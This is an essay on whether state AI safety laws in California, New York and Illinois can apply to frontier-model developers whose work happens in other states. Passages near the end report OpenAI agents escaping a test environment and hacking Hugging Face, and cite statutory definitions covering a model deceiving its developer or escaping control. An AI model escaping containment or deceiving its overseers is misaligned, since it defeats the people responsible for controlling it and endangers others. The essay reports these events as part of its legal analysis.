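# Whether State and Provincial AI Laws Can Reach Models Developed Elsewhere

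## Where a frontier model is made and who can make rules for it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Only a few companies train such models. Statutes usually call these companies developers, to distinguish them from the businesses that build products on a finished model and from the people who use those products. In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can regulate developers, and California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes aimed at frontier models.

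However, a model is rarely developed and used in only one state. Its engineers may work in one state, its training computers may be in another, and its customers live in every state. How far one state can regulate training, testing and release decisions that happen in another is unsettled in American law. Canada and Australia, where provinces and states also share power with a national government, face similar questions.

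### The steps, and where each one happens

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, from collecting data to monitoring a model after release. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

Developers begin by gathering text, images and other material from across the internet and filtering out duplicates, private information and dangerous content. This step has no clear location because software on a server in one state copies pages from machines around the world, while staff elsewhere decide what to keep.

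Pre-training comes next and is the most physical part of the process. The developer runs the data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained in how to respond to users. Some developers own their chips and others rent them. The chips are in a data center with a physical address, a power supply and a local tax bill, but the engineers who start and monitor the run can be a thousand miles away.

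In post-training, the developer refines the base model, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. This takes less computing than training the base model but far more human labor, some of it done by contractors who may work abroad. Developers alternate between refining the model and testing it until it meets their specifications.

Data centers are hard to hide, but the location of testing, risk decisions and incident reporting mostly has to be inferred from who does the work. Testing needs chips, which can be in any data center, and employees or outside specialists to design the tests and read the results. Decisions on risk (whether to release the model, and with what safeguards) are made wherever the executives and safety staff meet, which will usually be headquarters. The same people would normally write the safety framework, which describes how the developer assesses and limits severe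 risks.

A developer can then use the model inside the company before anyone outside sees it, or without ever releasing it. Employees work with it while it runs on distant chips. No sale takes place, which matters a good deal for any rule that depends on one. Outsiders know especially little about this internal use, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Developers usually release a model by opening access through a website or a software connection, though some let people download the model itself. Customers' home states become relevant only at release. Afterward, staff watch for problems and make updates. If there is a serious incident, the user who caused it, the people it harmed, the employee who writes the incident report and the agency that receives it may be in four different states.

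### Three developers with machines in other states

AI companies commonly keep their headquarters and their hardware in different places. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in April to stop a Colorado law on AI discrimination, lists California as the headquarters of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of their computing takes place outside the state.

The clearest case is OpenAI, which reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene, Texas. Oracle owns the chips there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a directory of data centers that the research group compiles from satellite images, filings and company statements. A Texas rule about the chips would therefore apply to Oracle as well as OpenAI.

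Anthropic's computing is more scattered. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude models ran on an Amazon cluster spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. The list of states came from one unnamed person, though Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* independently reports that Anthropic uses Amazon chips in Indiana. Most of the cluster's chips answered users' requests. Anthropic used a portion of the chips for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when demand rose, so the same building can be used for both training and service at different hours.

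xAI gave its principal place of business as Palo Alto, California. In xAI's *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis*, the company describes its Colossus supercomputer in Tennessee as "the computing power behind Grok", its main model. Yet its lawyers told the Colorado court that Grok "was developed in California". Both statements can be true if "developed" refers to the engineers' work and leaves out the machines', and a legislature that writes a law about models "developed in this state" ought to say which it has in mind.

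Developers can also consider the law when choosing where to build. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that xAI powered a second Memphis data center with gas turbines just over the border in Mississippi, "possibly to secure faster approval". Although the motive is uncertain, the turbines show how easily one project can straddle a state line.

Even a single training run may soon take place in more than one location, if some do not already. Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train and run models as one system. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* put the sites roughly 700 miles and five states apart. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that."

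### A company to test the rules on

Real developers have complicated structures and most are based in California, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each connection to a state. An invented company, Halyard, makes this easier. Its headquarters and all its safety staff are in Seattle, Washington. It trains its models at a data center in Texas and sells access online to people in New York and California, where it has no offices, employees or servers.

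| Step | Where it happens for Halyard |
|---|---|
| Choosing and filtering data | Staff in Seattle; source material from everywhere |
| Training | Chips in Texas, under instructions from Seattle |
| Testing | Staff in Seattle, chips in Texas |
| Decisions on risk | Seattle |
| Internal use | Staff in Seattle, chips in Texas |
| Release and sale | Online, to customers in New York and California |
| Incident reporting | Written in Seattle, about events that may occur anywhere |

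New York and California appear in one row, and perhaps in the last one when something goes wrong.

### Who may legislate

American states have a general power, called the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of people within their borders, while Congress can act only under powers that the Constitution lists. Jai Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of the venture capital firm a16z, draws this contrast in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded conversation about state AI laws. One of the listed powers is to regulate commerce among the states. A model that customers across the country use online is clearly interstate commerce, so Congress could almost certainly regulate frontier development.

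When Congress legislates within its powers, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states by statute from making their own rules on a subject. Both are forms of preemption, which requires a federal law. xAI acknowledged in April 2026 that Congress had seen several proposals for a national AI framework and had enacted none.

If no federal law preempts it, a state's law stands unless the Constitution itself forbids it. The most important constitutional limit here is the dormant Commerce Clause, a restriction on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce.

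Under these basic principles, Washington State can regulate people working in Seattle, Texas can regulate a data center in Texas, and New York can regulate what Halyard offers to New Yorkers. It is harder to say whether New York can regulate what Halyard does in Seattle and Texas before it offers anything.

### The case for leaving development to Congress

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, has made the fullest argument against state laws that reach models developed elsewhere. He presented it in testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee in September 2025 (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*) and again on a law journal's blog (*A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*). He concludes that "the development of frontier AI models is a national undertaking" and that states should govern how those models are used within their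 borders.

Frazier begins by saying that AI has made it easier for a malicious person to create a biological weapon, and that defenses have not kept up. He argues that a danger of that size concerns the whole country, and that the Constitution gives such matters to the federal government alone. He concludes that when Congress does nothing, a state gains no right to act in its place.

He next argues that all states have equal authority, however large their economies. California has no better claim than Delaware to govern people in Ohio, even though it has more buyers and a company can hardly ignore them. Ohioans cannot vote in California, but if a developer changes its model to comply with California law, they still get the changed model or wait longer for it.

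The natural rejoinder is that large states shape national products all the time. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in conditions it considered cruel, wherever the farm was. Frazier answers that a farmer can build new pens for the Californian market and leave the rest alone, whereas training a second model for one state is a billion-dollar undertaking of uncertain outcome. In his testimony he put it more shortly: "a pig is a pig", but models trained under two states' rules will differ. He offered a homelier comparison in the conversation that a16z published. California may set its own speed limits, he said, but it should not redesign the engine of every car in the country. (a16z invests in AI companies and has campaigned for the same division of labor.)

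Frazier objects to any one state setting terms for the nation, including the state where the work takes place. xAI made the narrower objection that Colorado was regulating systems that companies had developed entirely outside Colorado. A court could accept xAI's objection and still let Washington State regulate Halyard's safety staff, since they work in Seattle. Frazier's reasoning would stop Washington State as well, because its rules would also shape the model that everyone else receives.

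Frazier's point about cost is strongest against rules that alter the model, such as a ban on certain training data. It is much weaker against a rule that Halyard must publish its safety framework or report a serious incident, because Halyard can comply without training another model. Frazier himself would let states require disclosure in particular contexts, so how far his argument counts against such rules depends largely on how broadly one reads that exception.

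### The case for the state where the customer lives

The opposing view starts from the familiar rule that a company selling in a state must meet that state's rules. Halyard chose to sell to New Yorkers. On this view, New York is setting conditions for entering its own market, not giving orders to anyone in Texas, and Halyard can stay out if it dislikes those conditions.

Frazier's point about consent can also support regulation by New York. If only Washington State and Texas may regulate Halyard, New Yorkers must live with whatever risks are tolerated by legislators they can't vote for. Congress may never step in. Frazier would say that New Yorkers do vote for Congress, and that its inaction is also a decision. But the police power exists so that a state can protect its own people without waiting for anyone else, even from dangers the whole country shares.

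A practical argument also supports state action. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that the industry disclosed too little about how it acquires data, secures its models and tests them before release. Customers cannot learn these things by using the product. The researchers took no position on any particular bill, but they thought states could try out new policies while working to keep them consistent with one another, to spare developers needless burdens.

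The Colorado law that xAI challenged applied to anyone "doing business in" Colorado who developed an AI system. xAI accepted that this included it, because it had many registered users in Colorado, though no office there. It objected that the law reached too far beyond its business in the state, and said it could face liability over a medical decision about a Colorado resident at a clinic in another state. A New York law that covered only Halyard's sales to people in New York would be easier to defend.

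### Two meanings of "regulating products sold is enough"

People on both sides of this dispute say it is enough for a state to regulate products sold within its borders, but they mean different things by that.

One meaning is that a sale in New York gives the state enough of a legal basis to regulate how Halyard made the product. Supporters of state regulation need this claim to be true. Suppose New York forbids anyone to offer a frontier model to New Yorkers unless the developer has first tested whether it helps people make pathogens. This is a sale rule because it applies only to models offered in New York, but it is also a process rule because it concerns what Halyard does beforehand in Seattle and Texas.

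The other meaning is that New York can protect its residents by regulating the product and its uses, without regulating training. New York might require only that any model offered to New Yorkers refuse to help with pathogens, and let Halyard decide how to comply. Halyard might use a filter that checks answers before they reach the user, which xAI lists among the tools developers already have. Frazier makes this kind of claim when he says that states should protect people "at the point of use".

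Courts will decide the claim about reach, which is a question of constitutional law. The claim about protection is a factual one about where the dangers arise and whether a rule on the finished product can address them. Either claim can be true without the other. If product rules protect people well, a state that has no power over training has lost little. If they don't, the state's ability to protect people depends on whether a sale also lets it regulate the model's development. If both claims are false, New Yorkers must rely on legislators in Olympia, Austin or Washington, D.C., to make rules for Halyard's work before release.

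## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require, and of whom

The three American frontier statutes are process rules because they concern how a developer manages severe risks. Whether they are also sale rules depends on their coverage provisions, where the three laws differ most.

California enacted the first of the three laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to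 state laws on AI developers.

All three laws let developers decide how to control their risks, then require them to publish those decisions and keep to them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design the safeguards and gives public bodies some means of checking. No regulator has to approve a model before training or release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, endorses starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

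### Which developers the laws cover

The statutes identify companies by computing power and revenue. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

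New York and Illinois use the same figures as California. The original RAISE Act paired the computing threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version adopted California's definitions.

Neither figure depends on location. The chips can be in any state or country, and none of the $500 million has to come from customers in the state applying its law.

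Most of the duties, and all of the million-dollar penalties, apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but none of the three statutes sets a civil penalty for breaching these duties.

### Three different links to the state

SB 53 has no territorial limit. It applies to any developer that trains a large enough model, wherever the training takes place and whoever uses the result. Its definition of "deploy" refers only to making a model available to "a third party", who could live anywhere. California's legislators had already written a narrower rule in AB 2013, the state's earlier training-data law, which applies to AI systems made available to Californians. Read literally, SB 53 would require a safety framework from a laboratory in Singapore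 with no American customers.

New York's law does require a connection to the state. The 2025 version covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". The 2026 amendment repealed the entire article and replaced much of it with California's wording, but kept this limit. Section 1425 of the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, confines the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".

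That clause still gives the state broad reach. Because it says "in part", one group of New York customers is probably enough for the act to apply, and one engineer refining the model from home in Brooklyn may be too. The act defines "deploy" but not "develop" or "operate", so it is unclear whether a model running on chips in Texas is "operating" in New York when it carries out a task on a computer there.

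The New York test also applies to each model separately, so a court would have to decide whether anyone had developed, deployed or operated that particular model in the state. California's law, once it covers a company, extends to all of that company's frontier models.

Illinois fits neither pattern neatly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions and has no general section on scope. Only section 18 mentions a link to the state, barring a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The sections on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports have no such wording.

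| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Required link to the state | None in the text | The model must be developed, deployed or operating there, at least in part | Only for the disclosure statement |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and, for incidents, the attorney general too |
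| Maximum penalty on a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement.

### What developers must do, and where they do it

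The central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

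The developer chooses most of what its framework says, but must then follow it. If Halyard, the invented Seattle company, promises to run a particular test before every release and skips it once, it has broken the law in any state whose statute covers the company. Halyard could legally have left that test out of the framework, provided the framework still dealt with all ten topics.

The frameworks cover catastrophic risk, which is defined narrowly. The developer must be able to foresee that its model could materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The definition does not depend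 on where the victims are.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Whether or not it releases a model, a large developer must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report one to New York or Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

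Only Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. It may insist that the auditor read those documents on its premises, so the audit of a Seattle developer could take place entirely outside Illinois.

The following table sorts these duties by where Halyard would carry them out.

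| Where the required act happens | Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Carry out any tests or security measures there that the framework promises | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Headquarters | Write, publish, follow and annually review a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Headquarters | Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Headquarters | Give an independent auditor access | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
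| Release | Publish a transparency report, with risk summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filing to the state | Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Filing to the state | Summarize assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Filing to the state | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | No | Renew every two years | Renew every year |
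| Filing to the state | Send in the redacted audit report | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The data center row of the table is nearly empty because none of the statutes specifies how Halyard must run its chips in Texas, what data it must use or when it must stop a training run. The laws would affect the data center only through promises Halyard itself had made about testing or security. The burden falls mainly on the staff in Seattle, who have to make the assessments, write the documents and follow them.

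The statutes' reliance on duties to publish and report reflects what could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills through June 2026, found that the more demanding proposals had failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice had become law. Kevin Frazier's objection is also weakest against these duties. Halyard's framework could still commit it to add safeguards or delay a release, but Halyard would have written that commitment itself.

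Each law would let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting instead, if the state designates one. The developer would then not have to send those reports to the state.

### When a statute has no territorial limit

Courts have long presumed that a legislature means to regulate conduct inside its own state unless the text clearly shows a wider purpose, and they can apply this presumption to laws like SB 53. Because the presumption concerns what a statute means, a court can use it to narrow a law without deciding whether the Constitution would have allowed more. If the legislature wants the law to reach further, it can amend the statute to make that clear.

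The highest courts of all three states have applied some version of this rule, and they have not treated the location of a company's headquarters as decisive. *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) involved instructors from Colorado and Arizona who worked for Oracle in several states. Oracle had decided at its California offices that they were not entitled to overtime pay. The California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime rules to full days the instructors worked in California, but it would not apply the state's unfair competition law to their work elsewhere, because the unlawful act was the failure to pay and the agreed facts did not show that this happened in California.

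The Illinois Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), a dispute over the parts an insurer used to repair cars. Although State Farm had designed its policy at its Illinois headquarters, the court refused to apply the state's consumer fraud statute to customers whose dealings took place in other states, because the relevant events had not happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

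New York's highest court reached a comparable result in *Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002), in which a Florida customer accused a New York insurer of deception. The court required the deception itself to take place in New York, so it was not enough that the company had allegedly planned its sales campaign there. The statute in that case is part of the General Business Law, as is RAISE.

In these three cases the company was in the state, and the people who complained had dealt with it or worked for it elsewhere. Halyard's situation in California is the reverse, because its customers are in the state and it does all its work outside. *Patel v. Facebook* (2019) is closer to Halyard's situation. Facebook argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law could not apply to scans of users' faces on servers outside Illinois. A federal appeals court found it reasonable to infer that the legislature meant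 to protect people in Illinois even if some of the activity happened elsewhere.

However, the biometric law gives rights to an identifiable person whose face a company has scanned. SB 53 mostly requires documents that are useful to everyone but not owed to any particular customer, so it is harder to say where a violation of SB 53 occurs.

Suppose California's attorney general sues Halyard for failing to publish a framework. Halyard would argue that the failure occurred in Seattle, where its staff would have written the framework, and that nothing unlawful happened in California. The attorney general could respond that SB 53 has no limit like the one in AB 2013, and that its terms require courts to construe it liberally. But courts do not usually treat a broad word such as "person" as a clear statement that a law applies everywhere.

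The attorney general could also argue that SB 53 applies because Halyard sells to Californians and the framework concerns the model they use. A court could reasonably read the law as covering developers that offer frontier models in California, which would respect the presumption and still cover Halyard. A weaker argument is that the violation occurred in California because some of the missing documents should have gone to a state office in Sacramento. That reasoning would let a state regulate anything in the world by requiring documents about it.

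Such a reading leaves it unclear whether the law covers internal use. If a company's staff in Seattle use an unreleased model on chips in Texas, no Californian has bought or used anything. California would have to argue that the model could still cause harm in the state. That argument has some basis, since OpenAI's models got out of a testing environment in 2026 and broke into another company's systems. But a court that looks for a clear statement from the legislature may want more than the possibility of harm.

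In Illinois, both sides can cite section 18. The state can argue that legislators wrote a local link into that section and deliberately left it out of the others. A developer can argue that section 18 shows which companies the legislators had in mind throughout, and that they did not intend to require audits of companies that had no reason to file a disclosure statement. The developer's reading seems more natural because *Avery* requires a clear sign of wider reach, and an omission is a weak sign.

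### Halyard under each law

Assume that Halyard has passed both thresholds. It sells access in California and New York, but not in Illinois.

Read literally, SB 53 covers Halyard. Halyard must have a framework, publish reports when it releases models, and send California its incident reports and summaries on internal use. Cutting off its Californian customers would not clearly exempt it, because the statute does not mention customers. Halyard could avoid these duties only by relying on the presumption.

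RAISE will cover the model that Halyard sells to New Yorkers from January 1, 2027, because Halyard has deployed it there "in part". Halyard must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts by that date, and from then on it can face New York penalties if its Seattle staff don't follow its framework for that model. RAISE won't cover Halyard's next model, which only employees have used, until Halyard releases it in New York. Halyard must then publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, which means disclosing information about testing done before the law covered the model. If Halyard stopped serving New Yorkers and kept all other work on its models out of the state, RAISE would no longer apply.

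Halyard has no customers, staff or machines in Illinois, so it owes no disclosure statement there. Read literally, the Illinois act would still require it to report incidents to the state from 2027 and to hire an auditor every year from 2028. A court would very probably use the presumption to avoid this result. If Halyard started selling in Illinois, it would have to file the statement first, and its argument against the audit would become much weaker.

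New York's coverage rule is the clearest of the three, but it misses unreleased models. The state gave up some reach over internal use in exchange for a law whose connection to New York is easier to defend. On paper, the California and Illinois laws reach further, but it is uncertain how much of that reach would survive a challenge from an out-of-state developer.

### The record so far

Of the three states, only California has a record, and it is less than a year long. The major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53, but in 2026 they became legally required to follow them.

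In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign it to one of three tiers for each risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released models without doing so and broke SB 53 at least three times. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

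OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to the Midas Project, that policy does not include an assessment for loss of control. If so, the assessments under it could not have provided what OpenAI promised in the newer document. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

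The other major episode shows how narrow the reporting duty is. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A break-in at another company may not count as a critical safety incident under the statute. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

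State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law after the governor vetoed his earlier bill. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. By then OpenAI was disclosing more incidents involving its agents, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

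California sued OpenAI on November 16. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. The case is not necessarily a test of SB 53. The act leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so the state can pursue a hack that SB 53 did not require anyone to report. The case is also not a natural test of how far California law extends, since OpenAI is headquartered in the state.

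The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the act exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymized annual summaries on January 1, 2027. On the same date, the Department of Technology must give the legislature its first advice on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." New York's first summary of incidents is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

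## The constitutional limits on regulating conduct in other states

If a court decides that California's or New York's statute covers Halyard, the hypothetical company that works in Seattle and trains its models in Texas, Halyard can still argue that the Constitution bars the state from applying the statute to it. It could argue under the dormant Commerce Clause that the law interferes with trade among the states. It could also argue under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause that it has too little connection with the state for that state's law or courts to bind it fairly.

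### Three tests for a state law

In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), a case about drug prices, the Eighth Circuit listed three ways a state can violate the dormant Commerce Clause: by discriminating against interstate commerce in favor of its own, by burdening interstate commerce more than the benefits justify, or by controlling, in practical effect, commerce that takes place elsewhere.

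Discrimination is the most settled of these grounds, but it is unlikely to help Halyard. The three frontier statutes use the same thresholds for every developer. New York's and Illinois's laws mostly burden companies from other states, because most of the large developers are in California. But in *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations, even though Maryland had no oil producers, so the entire burden fell on outsiders.

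The balancing test takes its name from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which would have required it to build a $200,000 packing plant it didn't need. The Supreme Court struck down the order, saying that a law that treats everyone alike will stand unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." The Court was particularly suspicious of states requiring companies to do work within their borders that could be done more efficiently elsewhere. Illinois's audit rule avoids this problem because the auditor can work at Halyard's offices in Seattle. A rule requiring the audit to take place in Chicago would be much harder to defend.

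Halyard would most naturally argue that the frontier statutes violate the ban on extraterritorial regulation, because almost everything they require of it happens in Seattle. The law on extraterritorial regulation has also changed more than the law on any other ground for a challenge.

### Milk, takeovers and beer

The limit on regulating conduct in other states goes back to *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935). New York guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price and banned the sale of milk from other states unless the farmers there had received as much. The Supreme Court held that New York had no power to "project its legislation" into Vermont by regulating the price of milk there. It added that a state could not set wages for other states and then exclude goods from employers who paid less. A New York rule that excludes models from developers who skip safety tests has the same structure, so this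 passage would have been very useful to Halyard.

*Edgar v. MITE* (1982) involved an Illinois law that required state approval for the takeover of any company in which Illinois residents held at least 10 percent of the shares. The law could block a deal even when the buyer and all the sellers lived in other states. Four justices thought this was unconstitutional because Illinois was directly regulating transactions outside its borders. A majority struck the law down under *Pike*, treating its nationwide reach as the burden on interstate commerce.

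In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required out-of-state brewers to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. A brewer would have had to consider that law before cutting its price in Massachusetts. The Court had struck down a similar New York law on liquor prices three years earlier. In *Healy*, the justices wrote more broadly that a state could not pass a law whose "practical effect" was to control conduct beyond its borders.

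If judges had taken that sentence literally, few state laws on business would have survived. *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*, an extract on the Volokh Conspiracy law blog from an article co-written by Jack Goldsmith, points out that McDonald's writes different franchise contracts for different states, though it probably does most of that work at headquarters. Each of those states therefore affects what happens in the headquarters state.

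Lower courts looked for a narrower rule but disagreed on what it was. *Rethinking the Scope of State Power* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that the Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that a state could always attach conditions to sales within its borders. Schmitt reads decisions from four other circuits as allowing such conditions only if the state had a legitimate interest in the out-of-state conduct.

### The pork case

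In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the broad reading of *Healy*. The case concerned California's Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of the state's voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale of whole pork from a breeding pig or its immediate offspring if the farmer confined the breeding pig too tightly for it to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, and Schmitt notes that the state had already banned crates this small on its own farms. Nearly all the farmers who had to change their practices were therefore in other states.

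Two farm groups sued, alleging that farmers across the country would have to follow California's rule, including some who didn't want to sell there, because meatpackers cut up each pig and send the parts to many buyers. The trial court dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so the justices had to decide whether the farmers would have a valid claim if these allegations were true.

The farmers conceded that California was not discriminating against them. They argued instead that *Baldwin*, *Healy* and the liquor case created an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state.

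All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said that the older cases were about discrimination, because New York and Connecticut had used their price laws to take away competitors' price advantage. He said judges should read the phrase "practical effect" in that context and not treat it as a statute. Gorsuch also argued that the farmers' rule would endanger ordinary laws, since a state's income tax can lead a company to move and its environmental laws can determine where a factory is built.

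In *Ross*, Justice Gorsuch began from the premise that companies selling in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States." That helps New York a great deal, because RAISE applies to a model that Halyard sells to New Yorkers, just as Proposition 12 applied to pork that farmers sold to Californians. After *Ross*, Halyard cannot defeat the law simply by showing that it changes how people work in Seattle. It would have to show that regulating a model's development differs from regulating a farm in a way that matters, or that the burden is too great.

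### How the justices divided over the costs

The farmers also argued that Proposition 12 failed *Pike* balancing. They lost again, five to four, but the five justices in the majority did not agree on why. The Court divided over whether judges can weigh costs to farmers against moral benefits to Californians, and over whether the farmers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the farmers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
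|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | For California |
| Barrett | No | Yes | For California |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | For California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | To send the case back |

Six justices thought courts could weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the farmers had alleged a heavy enough burden. The farmers lost because only four justices held both views.

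Chief Justice John Roberts set out the alleged costs. Farmers would have to spend between $290 million and $348 million to rebuild pig housing and make up for lost productivity. The cost of producing a pig would rise by more than $13, or 9.2 percent.

Roberts relied on more than the amounts. He distinguished the cost of complying with a state's rule from wider harm to the national market, such as disease spreading among pigs. The important allegation for him was that California's law would bind even farmers who did not sell there. He considered these harms different in kind from the cost of the $200,000 packing plant in *Pike* or the $30 truck mudguards required by an Illinois law that the Court rejected in 1959. Gorsuch replied that other farmers might take over the sales to California, which would shift business from one group of out-of-state producers to another, as the law in *Exxon*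 had.

A developer might do better than the farmers on the weighing question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought that judges could not compare dollars with Californians' moral objection to cruelty. The frontier laws, however, are meant to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts are more used to valuing. If Barrett agreed that those benefits could be weighed, a developer that proved a large burden would get the comparison the farmers were denied. It might still lose, because preventing a catastrophe is a much weightier benefit than the one the farmers' opponents offered.

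Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate opinion comes closest to Kevin Frazier's objection that large states should not govern everyone else. Kavanaugh thought that because California buys 13 percent of the country's pork, many producers could not give up that market, and the state was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina. He asked what would stop a state from banning goods made by workers who earned less than $20 an hour.

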